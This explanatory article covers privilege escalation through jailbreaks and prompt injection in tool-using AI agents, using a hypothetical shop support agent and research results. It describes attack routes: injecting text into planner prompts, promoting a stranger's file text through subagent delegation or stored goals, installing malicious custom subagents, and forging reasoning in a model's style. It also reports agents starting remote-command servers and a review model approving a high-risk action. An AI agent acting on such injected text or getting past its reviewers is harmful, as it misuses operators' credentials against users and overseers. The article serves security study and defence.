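# Privilege escalation through jailbreaks in tool-using AI agents

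## What a tool-using agent is and what counts as privilege escalation

Privilege escalation through a jailbreak is an attack on AI agents that have more permissions than the people who talk to them. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools, such as a database search or a payment, and read the results. The operator, the company that deploys the agent, writes a role into the model's prompt and gives the tools accounts and passwords. An attacker who makes the model drop that role may be able to use the tools to read or change things the attacker has no permission to touch.

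Jailbreaks are older than agents. A jailbroken chatbot without tools produces text that it should have withheld, and the harm depends on what somebody does with that text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 128 papers on agent security and describes agents as hybrid software, part language model and part ordinary program. It treats the jailbreak as a known weakness whose effects grow with the agent's autonomy and access to outside systems, since an agent can leak data or alter records by itself.

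### The agent loop

A hypothetical online shop has 40,000 customers and a support agent on its website. The agent's role is to answer each logged-in customer's questions about their own orders. It has two tools, one that queries the order database and one that issues refunds. The database account that the query tool uses can read every customer's orders.

A customer logs in and asks why a parcel is late. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which contain the role and usually a description of each tool. The customer's message comes next. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's prompt into three parts: the developer's instruction, the user's input, and external context, which comes from the agent's memory or outside sources. At the start of the shop's conversation,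 there is little or no external context yet.

From this prompt the model produces a plan: find the customer's latest order, look up its delivery status, and write a reply. For the first step it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The model does not access the database directly. Simon Willison described the process in a June 2023 note, when OpenAI added the feature to its models (collected in Willison (2024), *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*). The developer sends the model a list of available functions, the model returns structured text with the function to call, and the developer's code runs the function and passes the result back.

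The shop's harness then runs the query, adds the returned rows to the prompt, and calls the model again. With the order's status now in the prompt, the model can output another tool call, perhaps a refund if the carrier has lost the parcel, or write the answer, which ends the loop. Each pass adds material to the prompt, and the model's next output depends on all of it.

An agent's planner turns a request into steps, and its executor carries them out by calling tools. Kim and colleagues, who call executors "actors", report that simple agents use one model for both jobs, while more complex agents use separate models, which allows finer security boundaries between them. In the shop, a single model is the planner and the harness's code is the executor.

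The executor holds the credentials, so the planner doesn't need the database password and may never have it in its prompt. This keeps the planner from leaking the password, but anyone who controls the planner's output can still control what the harness does with the database account, without learning the password. Kim and colleagues describe credential vaults, which store keys apart from the agent's code, and note that many agent frameworks still steer developers towards keeping keys unencrypted in the program's settings. A vault in the shop would stop an attacker from taking the key, but the agent would still use the key to answer queries.

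The survey by Kim and colleagues separates retrieval tools, such as the shop's query tool, which collect information, from execution tools, such as its refund tool, which change something outside the agent. It also links an agent's design to its risks: the more freely the model chooses its own sequence of steps, the more chances an attacker has to redirect it. The damage that follows depends largely on the data the agent can access and the actions it can take. An agent that is hard to redirect could therefore still do far more damage than one that is easy to redirect.

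### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do what its training or its operator's instructions forbid. A prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model takes as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text as a user, and indirect if the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or, in the shop, the delivery note on an order. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user is the attacker in a direct injection but the victim in an indirect one. A direct injection needs only access to the input box, while in an indirect one a single doctored document can reach everyone whose application retrieves it.

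Authors draw the line between jailbreaks and injections in different places. Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of it. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his wording. For Willison, an attack is prompt injection only if it works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt that a developer wrote, while jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters inside the model. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reprints a May 2023 talk with a harmless example of injection. The developer's prompt asks for a translation into French, but the user's text asks for pirate talk instead. The model answers like a pirate, so the application fails even though no safety filter has failed.

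Willison (2024) published a post in March titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Two months earlier, he had criticized NIST, the American standards agency, for classifying jailbreaking as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, also classifies it that way, defining jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Blue41's *prompt injection 101*, a primer hosted at the university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and injection as one method of reaching it. According to Deng and colleagues, injection works because the model cannot tell user input from system instructions, and jailbreaking works because user instructions can mislead it.

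The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how we classify attacks on the shop's agent. Suppose a logged-in customer writes a message that makes the model set its role aside and fetch a stranger's order. By Willison's definitions this is prompt injection and probably not jailbreaking, since safety filters aren't meant to stop a model from fetching an order from a database. Brodt and colleagues would count it as a jailbreak, because they include the limits in the system prompt as well as the refusals learned in training. Their broader definition fits agents better. A line in the shop's system prompt confines the support agent to one customer, so a definition limited to safety training would miss the attack. When a jailbreak makes the model stop following its assigned role and follow the attacker, the result is a role override.

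Brodt and colleagues also treat injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. The injection is complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context. A jailbreak is then needed only if the model's training or instructions would otherwise block the request, so an injection can succeed alone. For example, if the delivery note on an order tells the agent to refund that order, the model may comply because refunds are part of its ordinary work.

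### Authority, confused deputies and least privilege

Computer security had terms for misused permissions long before language models. A principal is a person or program in whose name a system can authorise an action, and its authority is the set of actions it may take. Privilege escalation means getting a system to perform an action or release data outside one's own authority. Vertical escalation goes upwards, as when an ordinary employee's account acquires an administrator's rights. Horizontal escalation goes sideways, as when one customer of a website opens another customer's invoices by changing a number in the address bar.

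The shop's agent makes both kinds of escalation possible. Customers have authority only over their own orders, so using the agent to read another customer's order is a sideways move. If the shop's rules let only staff approve refunds after thirty days, a customer who gets the agent to issue one has moved upwards by using an employee's authority.

In each case the attacker's own account does not change. The agent performs the forbidden action using permissions it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy named this pattern in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In Hardy's example, a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the billing records. The compiler let users choose a file for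 debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The support agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The database checks the shop's account, which may read every order, and has no information about whose message led to the query. Kim and colleagues use "confused deputy" for a case between agents, where one agent gains a privilege through the capabilities of another. In the shop, the problem can arise with only one agent, because the customer and the agent are already on opposite sides of a privilege boundary. The agent's planner may also be easier to misdirect than the compiler was. To misuse the compiler, someone had to notice an odd combination of file names, whereas the planner is meant to accept requests in ordinary language.

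What an agent is allowed to do depends on whose identity it acts under. Kim and colleagues distinguish identities tied to the human user, to the agent, and to a single task, the last of which can expire when the task is done. They find no settled answer to which of these an action should belong to. The shop uses an identity tied to the agent, so a query about one customer's parcel and a query about all 40,000 customers reach the database from the same account, which is allowed to run both.

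Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The shop's database account violates this principle because it can read every customer's orders, while the job at any moment requires only one customer's. The system prompt does instruct the model to keep to the logged-in customer, but the database never receives that instruction, so the restriction lasts only as long as the model follows it.

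Kim and colleagues report that access settings for agents are complicated enough that even technical users misconfigure them and grant too much access. They still recommend least privilege for agents, along with complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which requires the system to check every access to a protected resource. They list as an open problem how to divide an agent into parts that each hold only the privileges they need, without making the agent much less useful.

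### Three uses of "privilege escalation"

Writers on jailbreaks use the phrase "privilege escalation" in three ways, and a success rate measured for one cannot stand in for another.

"Privilege escalation" sometimes refers to a rhetorical style. In a 2023 study of jailbreak styles, Yi Liu and colleagues apply the term to prompts that claim a higher rank, for instance by telling the model that it is in a mode with special powers. Such a claim doesn't change anyone's permissions, but it may change what the model outputs, so it is another way to attempt a jailbreak.

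Brodt and colleagues use the phrase for what a successful jailbreak does to the model. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and that an attack of this kind can pass through seven stages:

1. initial access, by prompt injection
2. privilege escalation, by jailbreaking
3. reconnaissance
4. persistence, by planting text in the agent's memory or in the documents it retrieves
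5. command and control
6. lateral movement to other systems or users
7. actions on the objective, such as stealing data or making unauthorised transactions

In this scheme, "privilege" is the model's willingness to use abilities that it was trained, or instructed in its system prompt, to withhold. Brodt and colleagues define it this way because a language model has no conventional user accounts or root access (full control of a machine). This reasoning is right about a model on its own but less helpful for an agent, whose tools do run under conventional accounts. The shop's database, for example, has a user, a password and a list of permissions.

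Brodt and colleagues base their claim that attacks run through many stages on 36 studies and incidents involving deployed systems. At least 21 of these crossed four or more stages according to the abstract, but the introduction gives the minimum as 15. Both counts support the claim that multistage attacks exist, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds or how many of the attacks obtained data that the attacker had no right to see. Brodt and colleagues offer the stages as an aid to thinking and acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge them.

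The remaining use comes from ordinary computer security, where "privilege escalation" means gaining access beyond the attacker's authority. From here on, the term has only that meaning. The American non-profit MITRE gives a similar definition in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that it keeps up to date. The July 2026 edition describes privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. Its examples range from full control of a machine to permission to perform one specific function, which is roughly what a refund tool provides.

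According to MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry, attackers may jailbreak a model to escalate privileges, so that they can invoke tools or perform actions for their own purposes. MITRE classes jailbreaks that get past a model's guardrails to extract information or harmful text separately, as defence evasion, so it uses a different name for a good part of what Brodt and colleagues call privilege escalation. A companion entry on invoking an agent's tools describes the shop's problem almost exactly. Agents may have tools that users cannot reach directly, and attackers can go through the agent to use them. MITRE grades that technique "Demonstrated", a step below the "Realized" it gives to prompt injection in general.

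A jailbreak and an unauthorised access can each occur without the other. If the shop's database account could read only the logged-in customer's orders, a customer who completely jailbroke the planner could make it plan any query but would still retrieve only their own orders. Because the account can read other customers' orders, a customer who mistypes an order number may receive a stranger's address, which they have no authority to see, even though there was no attacker or jailbreak and the model followed its instructions.

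## How an attacker's text gets into the planner's prompt

An attacker can get text into the planner's prompt without breaking into the shop's systems. The harness adds every customer's message to the prompt so that the planner can answer it. An attacker only needs to write somewhere the harness reads from, and these places differ greatly in who can write to them.

### One sequence of tokens

A harness keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a type. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes system messages, user messages, model output and tool output. After one query, the shop's list holds one of each: the role description, the customer's question, the model's tool call and the rows from the database.

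The model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a chat template, which differs from model to model, joins the messages end to end and adds markers that show the type of each one. Only these markers separate the operator's instructions from the customer's question or the contents of a database row. The model has no separate channel for instructions and processes all of the text with the same attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another.

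If a customer adds a paragraph to a question about a parcel, the template puts that paragraph in the planner's prompt, shortly after the role description and in the same form. Training teaches models to give the system prompt more weight, but they don't always do so, and they can follow the customer's paragraph instead.

Hofer and colleagues write the agent's input as x = C(x_fixed, x_adv), where C embeds the attacker's text, x_adv, in the rest of the input, x_fixed. The attacker does not control x_fixed, which includes the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions. The attacker looks for the x_adv that maximizes the probability of a chosen output, such as a statement that the agent will now send a certain email. Because x_fixed already explains which tools exist and how to call them, x_adv only has to redirect the model.

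*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents with a separate planner and executor, includes the planner's system prompt. The prompt describes the planner's job, shows the current state of the environment, lists all the tools, and requires a plan in which each step names a tool and its arguments. The planner itself may call only one tool, which is read-only. Under its own prompt, the executor must carry out the planner's steps exactly in order, so whoever controls the plan controls the tools, as in the shop. Putting the state of the environment inside the planner's system prompt also creates a weakness. If that state included an email from a stranger, the stranger's words would appear among the operator's instructions.

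### Entry points and the access they require

The easiest way for an attacker to get text into the planner's prompt is to send it as a user message. Anyone who can open the shop's chat window can write directly into the planner's first input. Requiring a login limits this to people with accounts, but does little to stop an attacker who is a customer. If the agent serves only a company's employees, the attacker must be an employee or have taken over an employee's account.

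Outsiders can also put text in content that the agent reads, which is called indirect injection, but they have to wait for another person's request to lead the agent to it. For example, anybody can email an assistant that reads an inbox. In Hofer and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the body of such an email, or a document or web page, but not the user's request or the system prompt.

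An attacker's text can reach the prompt and still fail. Hofer and colleagues tested two automated attack methods in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, bank transfers, travel bookings and team chat while a program checks what the agent did. They used 80 pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal. In the more effective method, a language model writes attack texts and revises them in response to the target's replies. This method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The other method, which needs access to the model's internals, succeeded in 24.1%.

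Against GPT-5, the better method succeeded in about 5% of attempts. Hofer and colleagues also report success in 30% of cases when they allowed four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each could succeed in at most 20% of cases, so attempts must have been counted differently for the two figures. Texts optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker who cannot test texts on the target model is at a disadvantage.

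Messages between the planner and executor normally travel inside the operator's own systems, so only someone who has compromised part of those systems or has access through their job can alter them directly. Outsiders can still get text into these messages indirectly, because the executor's reports to the planner may contain whatever the tools returned, such as a delivery note that a stranger wrote.

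Editing the system prompt requires control of the operator's configuration, which an outsider does not have. An attacker who has that control has little need for a jailbreak, because they can write the model a different role.

*A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to map such attacks, describes 12 ways to attack an invented all-purpose assistant, sorted by whether they target its perception, its "brain" (reasoning, planning and memory) or its actions. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Mo and colleagues measured nothing. Only two concern planning. In one, a web page returns misleading feedback, such as a request for a password, which the assistant considers when deciding its next steps. In the other, the assistant divides a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. For example, a request to send out a user's address might raise suspicion,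 but opening a profile, finding an address and calling a tool are all routine.

Neither scenario adds a jailbreak to the planner's prompt. Mo and colleagues discuss jailbreaking immediately after the scenarios as a related attack, and cite two earlier studies of jailbroken groups of agents as evidence that the danger is real. Their paper supports the claim that planning is exposed to attack, but gives no evidence that jailbreaking the planner works.

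In one scenario, categorized under working memory, a user uploads harmful files and appends an invented conversation in which the assistant and its subordinate agents agree that the files need no inspection. The assistant passes this conversation on, and the agent responsible for detecting malware never inspects the files. If this worked, a person with access only to the chat window would have placed text in the messages between agents.

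### Measuring the planner against the executor

Dong and colleagues measured attacks through several of these entry points using PEAR, a benchmark with 84 ordinary user tasks and 120 attack tasks. They adapted the user tasks, which cover banking, team chat, travel and office work, from AgentDojo after removing some that never succeeded. There are ten attack tasks for each combination of the four settings and three goals. The goals are harmful actions, such as starting recurring payments to the attacker; privacy leaks, such as copying out the contents of private channels; and resource exhaustion, such as sending the agent into an endless loop.

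Dong and colleagues first gave the agent the attack tasks alone, as ordinary user requests. They tested three pairs of planner and executor models from the GPT-5 family and three from Gemini 2.5. Harmful actions succeeded in 81.0% to 93.0% of runs, privacy leaks in 69.0% to 80.5%, and exhaustion in 73.0% to 100%.

These rates are weak evidence of privilege escalation, because a legitimate user could have made some of the same requests. One task asks the banking agent to change the password and first name on the user's account, and the request contains no sign that the user is an impostor. Dong and colleagues also report that, within a model family, pairs that are better at ordinary tasks are easier to attack. They base this on three pairs per family, and the three GPT pairs differ by less than three percentage points in ordinary task success.

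The injection tests are more informative because the user has asked for something else, so the attacker's action is plainly unauthorised. Dong and colleagues combined every user task with ten harmful-action tasks and ten privacy tasks, which gave 840 cases for each goal and 1,680 in total. They left out exhaustion because any injection adds time and retries, which would have counted as success. One agent used GPT-5-mini as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor, and the other used Gemini-2.5-flash for both. They used Claude and DeepSeek models only in the tests of ordinary tasks.

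The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded, with the access that each position would demand of a real attacker.

| Where the attack text was added | Access an attacker would need | GPT pair, harmful actions | Gemini pair, harmful actions | GPT pair, privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the planner's first input | Ability to write or add to the user's request | 82.0% | 88.6% | 72.7% |
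| End of the planner's message to the executor | The operator's internal messages | 60.6% | 85.4% | 52.9% |
| End of the executor's message to the planner | The operator's internal messages | 76.1% | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Planner's system prompt | The operator's configuration | 84.4% | 85.2% | 69.5% |
| Executor's system prompt | The operator's configuration | 70.9% | 85.2% | 62.1% |

In the Gemini pair's privacy tests, attacks placed at the end of the planner's first input succeeded 78.5% of the time, again more often than attacks at either of the other two message positions.

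An average over these rows would not describe any real attacker. A customer of the shop, for example, has the access in the top row and none of the others. Rates from different studies are just as hard to combine, even when the studies share a test environment. Hofer and colleagues measured 5% on GPT-5 with an attacker who could write only inside content that a tool returned, whereas the 82.0% was measured on smaller models with the attacker's text placed directly after the user's request.

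Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of attacking the planner to its place in the chain. A misled planner divides the whole task into the wrong steps, and the executor, which is instructed to follow the plan, turns each step into a tool call. Text that reaches only the executor has to compete with a plan it did not influence. Such text usually corrupts one part of the work, and the planner can still revise the rest when it sees the result.

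This explanation is plausible, but the size of the advantage is less certain than the GPT columns suggest. The GPT pair uses different models as planner and executor, so comparing the two positions also compares GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano. The Gemini pair uses the same model in both positions. For harmful actions in that pair, the planner's first input scored only about three points higher than the message to the executor, and the two system prompts scored the same.

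The results are also harder to interpret because Dong and colleagues count text in the executor's reply as an attack on the executor, although the planner reads that reply. For harmful actions in the GPT pair, this position did about 15 points better than the executor's input, as one would expect if misleading the planner matters most. In the Gemini pair, it did about 7 points worse.

Comparisons between the GPT and Gemini families also need caution because the two received different linking texts. Dong and colleagues wrote these short texts to make each attack task fit its surroundings, and the Gemini versions are generally more forceful. They argue that such wording can raise success substantially, but adding it to the plain attack tasks raised the rate for harmful actions only from 85.0% to 85.8% in the GPT pair and left it at 83.5% in the Gemini pair.

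### How a harness promotes outside text

PEAR assumes the attacker can edit a system prompt. In August 2026, He et al. showed that an outsider's text can end up in the system prompt, or in place of the user's request, through a harness's normal operation. They studied coding agents, which read and write a developer's files and run commands on the developer's machine.

Model providers train their models to weigh instructions by source, a defence called the instruction hierarchy. He et al. reduce it to three levels. Tool output ranks lowest, user messages come next, and everything the harness places above user messages, such as the system prompt, ranks highest. For a piece of text c, they write P(c) for the level at which it first enters the agent and P_har(c) for the level the harness gives it in a later prompt. The attack depends on getting the harness to make P_har(c) higher than P(c).

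He and colleagues call this "instruction privilege escalation". They use "privilege" to mean the text's rank inside a prompt, so "promotion" is a clearer word here. Promotion alone does not give the attacker access to anything, but it makes the model more likely to act on the attacker's text.

An attacker's text can get into the planner's prompt through delegation. A main agent reads a file and hands part of the work to a subagent, which is a separate model call with its own prompt. The harness enters the task in that prompt as a user message. If the task came from text an attacker put in the file, it now looks like the user's request, and the prompt doesn't record where it came from.

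Harnesses also differ in the level at which text first enters the prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads a project file called AGENTS.md at the user level, while the Kimi and OpenCode harnesses load it at the top level. An ordinary file that the agent opens with a tool enters at the lowest level.

He and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Codex with GPT-5.5. A file in the project asked the agent to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine, and the server's code made this obvious. When the main agent handled the request itself, it inspected the code and refused, but when it passed the same request to a subagent, the subagent started the server. A second model that reviewed the agent's actions rated starting the server as high risk but still approved it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

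The attacker in these tests controls only files that the agent will read. They know how the harness builds its prompts but cannot change the user's request, the models, the harness or its permission settings. These limits are realistic for an outsider whose code a developer downloads. By the usual definition, the attack begins with a prompt injection, because the main agent has to act on a suggestion in a stranger's file, although He and colleagues say the attack does not rely on prompt injection. The suggestion concerns only who should do the work, so it looks less suspicious to the model.

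They tested 13 attack objectives:

- four against confidentiality: stealing a service key, stealing data from a logged-in session, copying data from a remote machine, and sending a phishing email
- three against integrity: rerouting code traffic, installing a false security certificate, and running an unknown program
- four against availability: deleting a database, deleting developer tools, stopping a security monitor, and scheduling recurring requests for the attacker
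- two that give lasting remote control of the machine

Each test used one of two permission settings. Under full access, the harness runs every tool call without further checks. Under automatic review, which three of the six harnesses offer, a second model reads the agent's recent history and decides whether the user has authorised the action.

For comparison, He and colleagues tried three kinds of ordinary injection in a project file, with ten attempts for each method. One presents the attack as a compulsory security check, another imitates the model's own reasoning, and the third imitates the markers of a user message. The models often recognised the imitations as attacks. The table shows how many of the 13 objectives the best ordinary method reached under full access, and the success rate per attempt for promotion through delegation, which reached all 13 in every harness.

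| Harness and model | Objectives reached by ordinary injection | Promotion, per attempt, full access | Promotion, per attempt, automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 61.7% | not offered |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 64.9% | not offered |
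| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 72.5% | not offered |

Ordinary injection reached no objective under automatic review. "All 13 objectives" counts an objective as reached if one of up to ten attempts succeeded, so the rates per attempt are a better guide to the danger. Once the harness had promoted the text, the attack succeeded in at least 86.7% of cases in every configuration. Claude Code's lower rate under full access came entirely from the main agent, which often did not hand the task over.

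Two features of the experiment's design make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the change of level. First, He et al. adapted their attack to the harness, with a less direct version for Claude Code, but took the ordinary methods from earlier papers. Second, delegation changes how much information an agent has as well as how the text is labeled. The main agent that refused to start the server had read the stranger's file and inspected the code, while the subagent received only a short instruction to run something. The subagent may have complied because the request seemed to come from the user, because it had less information, or both.

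An attacker's text can also reach the top level, the system prompt. Many harnesses let users define custom subagents, each with its own system prompt. In a further test, the attack used delegation to install such a subagent, which the harness then loaded in later sessions. The installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code and in 76.9% to 100% on the other harnesses.

When the subagent's prompt spelled out the harmful behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. Claude Code refused every time. When the prompt instead referred to harmful code in a separate file, the attack achieved every objective on every harness, including Claude Code. Success per attempt ranged from 65.0% to 100% under full access and from 61.9% to 76.5% under review. So even at the highest level, some models refused an instruction because of its content, but only when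 the prompt spelled that content out.

An attacker's text can also get into the prompt without delegation. Some harnesses let an agent store a goal, which the harness repeats until the agent finishes, or schedule a prompt for later. In both cases, the stored text comes back as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, two under full access and two under review. Attacks through each route achieved all 13 objectives. A scheduled prompt is harder to trace because the agent may act on it long after reading the file it came from.

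## Why a model drops the role it was given

The role in the support agent's system prompt is only text. The shop's database compares each query with a list of permissions, but the model has no such check. It computes its next token from all the text in the prompt. The role affects the result only to the extent that the model has been trained to weight it more heavily than the text that follows.

### A learned preference for the operator's text

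The provider's software inserts the markers between messages, so a customer can't normally type a real one. The markers affect the model's behavior only because developers trained it on conversations that contain them, often rewarding it for prioritizing the operator's text.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how strong this preference is when nobody is attacking. In each of their 1,080 scenarios, up to five sources give conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning switched on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

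When the operator's instruction came first and a conflicting one came later, the Qwen 3 models followed the operator in 6% to 17% of cases, the Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. These percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions. If replies that took no action are included, the larger gpt-oss model falls to 51% and the smaller to 35%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, which probably explains why it followed the operator more often, although the model families also differ in other ways.

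Laddha and colleagues also sent the operator's words in a user message, with a text label naming the operator as the source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse than the labelled user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This is a concern for operators who rely on the system prompt to govern tools. The cause may be the placement of the operator's words rather than the role marker, because chat templates put tool descriptions beside those words in the system or developer message, whereas the labelled version comes after the descriptions. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

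*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of contradictory instructions about format, wording and style, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. Every model followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the two messages conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 10% of the time, the lowest rate, and the best model followed it 96% of the time. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role, and its template pastes the operator's text into the user's message.

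To isolate the system message's authority, Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared conflicts between a system message and a user message with the same two instructions inside one user message. Moving the first instruction to the system message raised its success rate by 45 points on Gemma-4-31B and by 20 on gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 on Llama-3.1-8B. They call models like Llama "anti-hierarchy". The label may be too strong, because the move also splits the instructions between two messages. Laddha and colleagues found that splitting alone lowers the first instruction's success rate by 20 to 61 points. Models followed it in 72% to 95% of conflicts inside one message and 23% to 63% across two. The split is less likely to explain the gains on Gemma and gpt-oss, since it should have lowered the success rate there too.

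A model that sets an instruction aside seldom mentions it. Laddha and colleagues ran a keyword search on replies in the two-way conflicts and found that at most 2.9% flagged or hedged the disagreement. The shop could not rely on the agent's answers to show that the agent had stopped following its role.

### Competing goals and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an influential explanation of jailbreaks, proposing two weaknesses in safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One weakness, competing objectives, arises because developers also train the model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with those goals. For example, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because it has learned to follow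 harmless requests about wording, and it then continues with the harmful answer because a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening in ordinary text.

The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so the model can have abilities that safety training didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, and it answered harmful requests encoded that way.

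Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that came from the developers' own safety testing. The researchers then altered the attacks to see which parts mattered. When they replaced the agreeable opening with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack included rules against apologies and disclaimers. When they reversed those rules, it no longer worked on any prompt.

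The success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to design compound attacks, on the idea that a model may resist each technique alone but fail against a combination outside its safety training.

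Unlike a safety rule, a role is written differently by each operator. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of instruction priority, covers both by treating a jailbreak as a priority failure whenever it makes a model act against a higher-ranking instruction. Wei and colleagues did not study roles, but the two weaknesses they described apply by analogy. The shop wants its agent to help the customer and to access only that customer's orders, and a customer can write a request that makes these aims conflict. The developer never trained the model on this shop's rule, so the model has to rely on a general habit of following operators. Refusal training helps little because looking up an order is harmless in itself.

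### Text that sounds like somebody else

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds and largely disregard the role markers around it. To measure this, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning and its answers. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a token. Since the words were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

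They then applied the probe to real users' messages placed inside tool-output markers, where an indirect injection would appear. In four open models, the probe still scored these messages 76% to 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output. Text written in a user's style evidently produces much the same internal state as the user marker does, and the style had the larger effect.

Ye and colleagues built an attack on this finding. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they learn in training to act on its conclusions. The attack adds forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, to a harmful request. Across 313 harmful requests, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often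 as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model reworded the forgeries to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

On this account, a model could give a customer's message some of the operator's authority if the message reads like an operator's note. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where models often ignored system instructions but readily complied with claims of authority or expertise in ordinary language. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call a model's failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse" and list it as the main mechanism behind jailbreaks of agents. Their survey classifies the failure but does not test what causes it.

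Ye and colleagues go further and claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but other results suggest that role markers have some effect. Laddha and colleagues tested the gpt-oss models with the operator's instruction placed last. The models followed it in about 88% of conflicts when it was in a real developer message, but in only 54% to 63% when it was labelled text in a user message. The instruction and its position were the same in both cases, which suggests that the marker caused the difference. An attacker who imitates another role therefore has to overcome the marker's effect, at least on gpt-oss, and the forged reasoning shows that this is possible.

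### Long conversations

A role might also weaken gradually as a conversation grows, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that priority failures are harder to study in realistic conversations, where many turns may separate a rule from the instruction that conflicts with it. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) compares a conflict that the user introduces only in the first turn with one that persists. The first-turn test measures whether a model recovers from a conflict, not whether a rule fades over time. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) treats long conversations as a case of mismatched generalization, since safety training at that time contained little multi-turn dialogue.

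Researchers have more directly measured a preference for later text. When Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between the user's message, a tool result and a saved note in both orders, the later text prevailed in 69% to 89% of conflicts on Qwen 3, 60% to 81% on Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% on gpt-oss. Their test conversations had at most six tool turns, so the results show a preference for recent text but do not show slow decay. In an agent, the role stays at the top of the prompt while messages and database rows accumulate below it, so on a model with this preference, each addition has an advantage over the role.

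Ye and colleagues found that the further a token is from the start of the prompt, the less the model represents it as system text, and that inserting system markers did not change this. The finding may explain why the later lines of a long system prompt have less influence on the model. It doesn't show that the first lines lose influence as a conversation goes on, because their position never changes.

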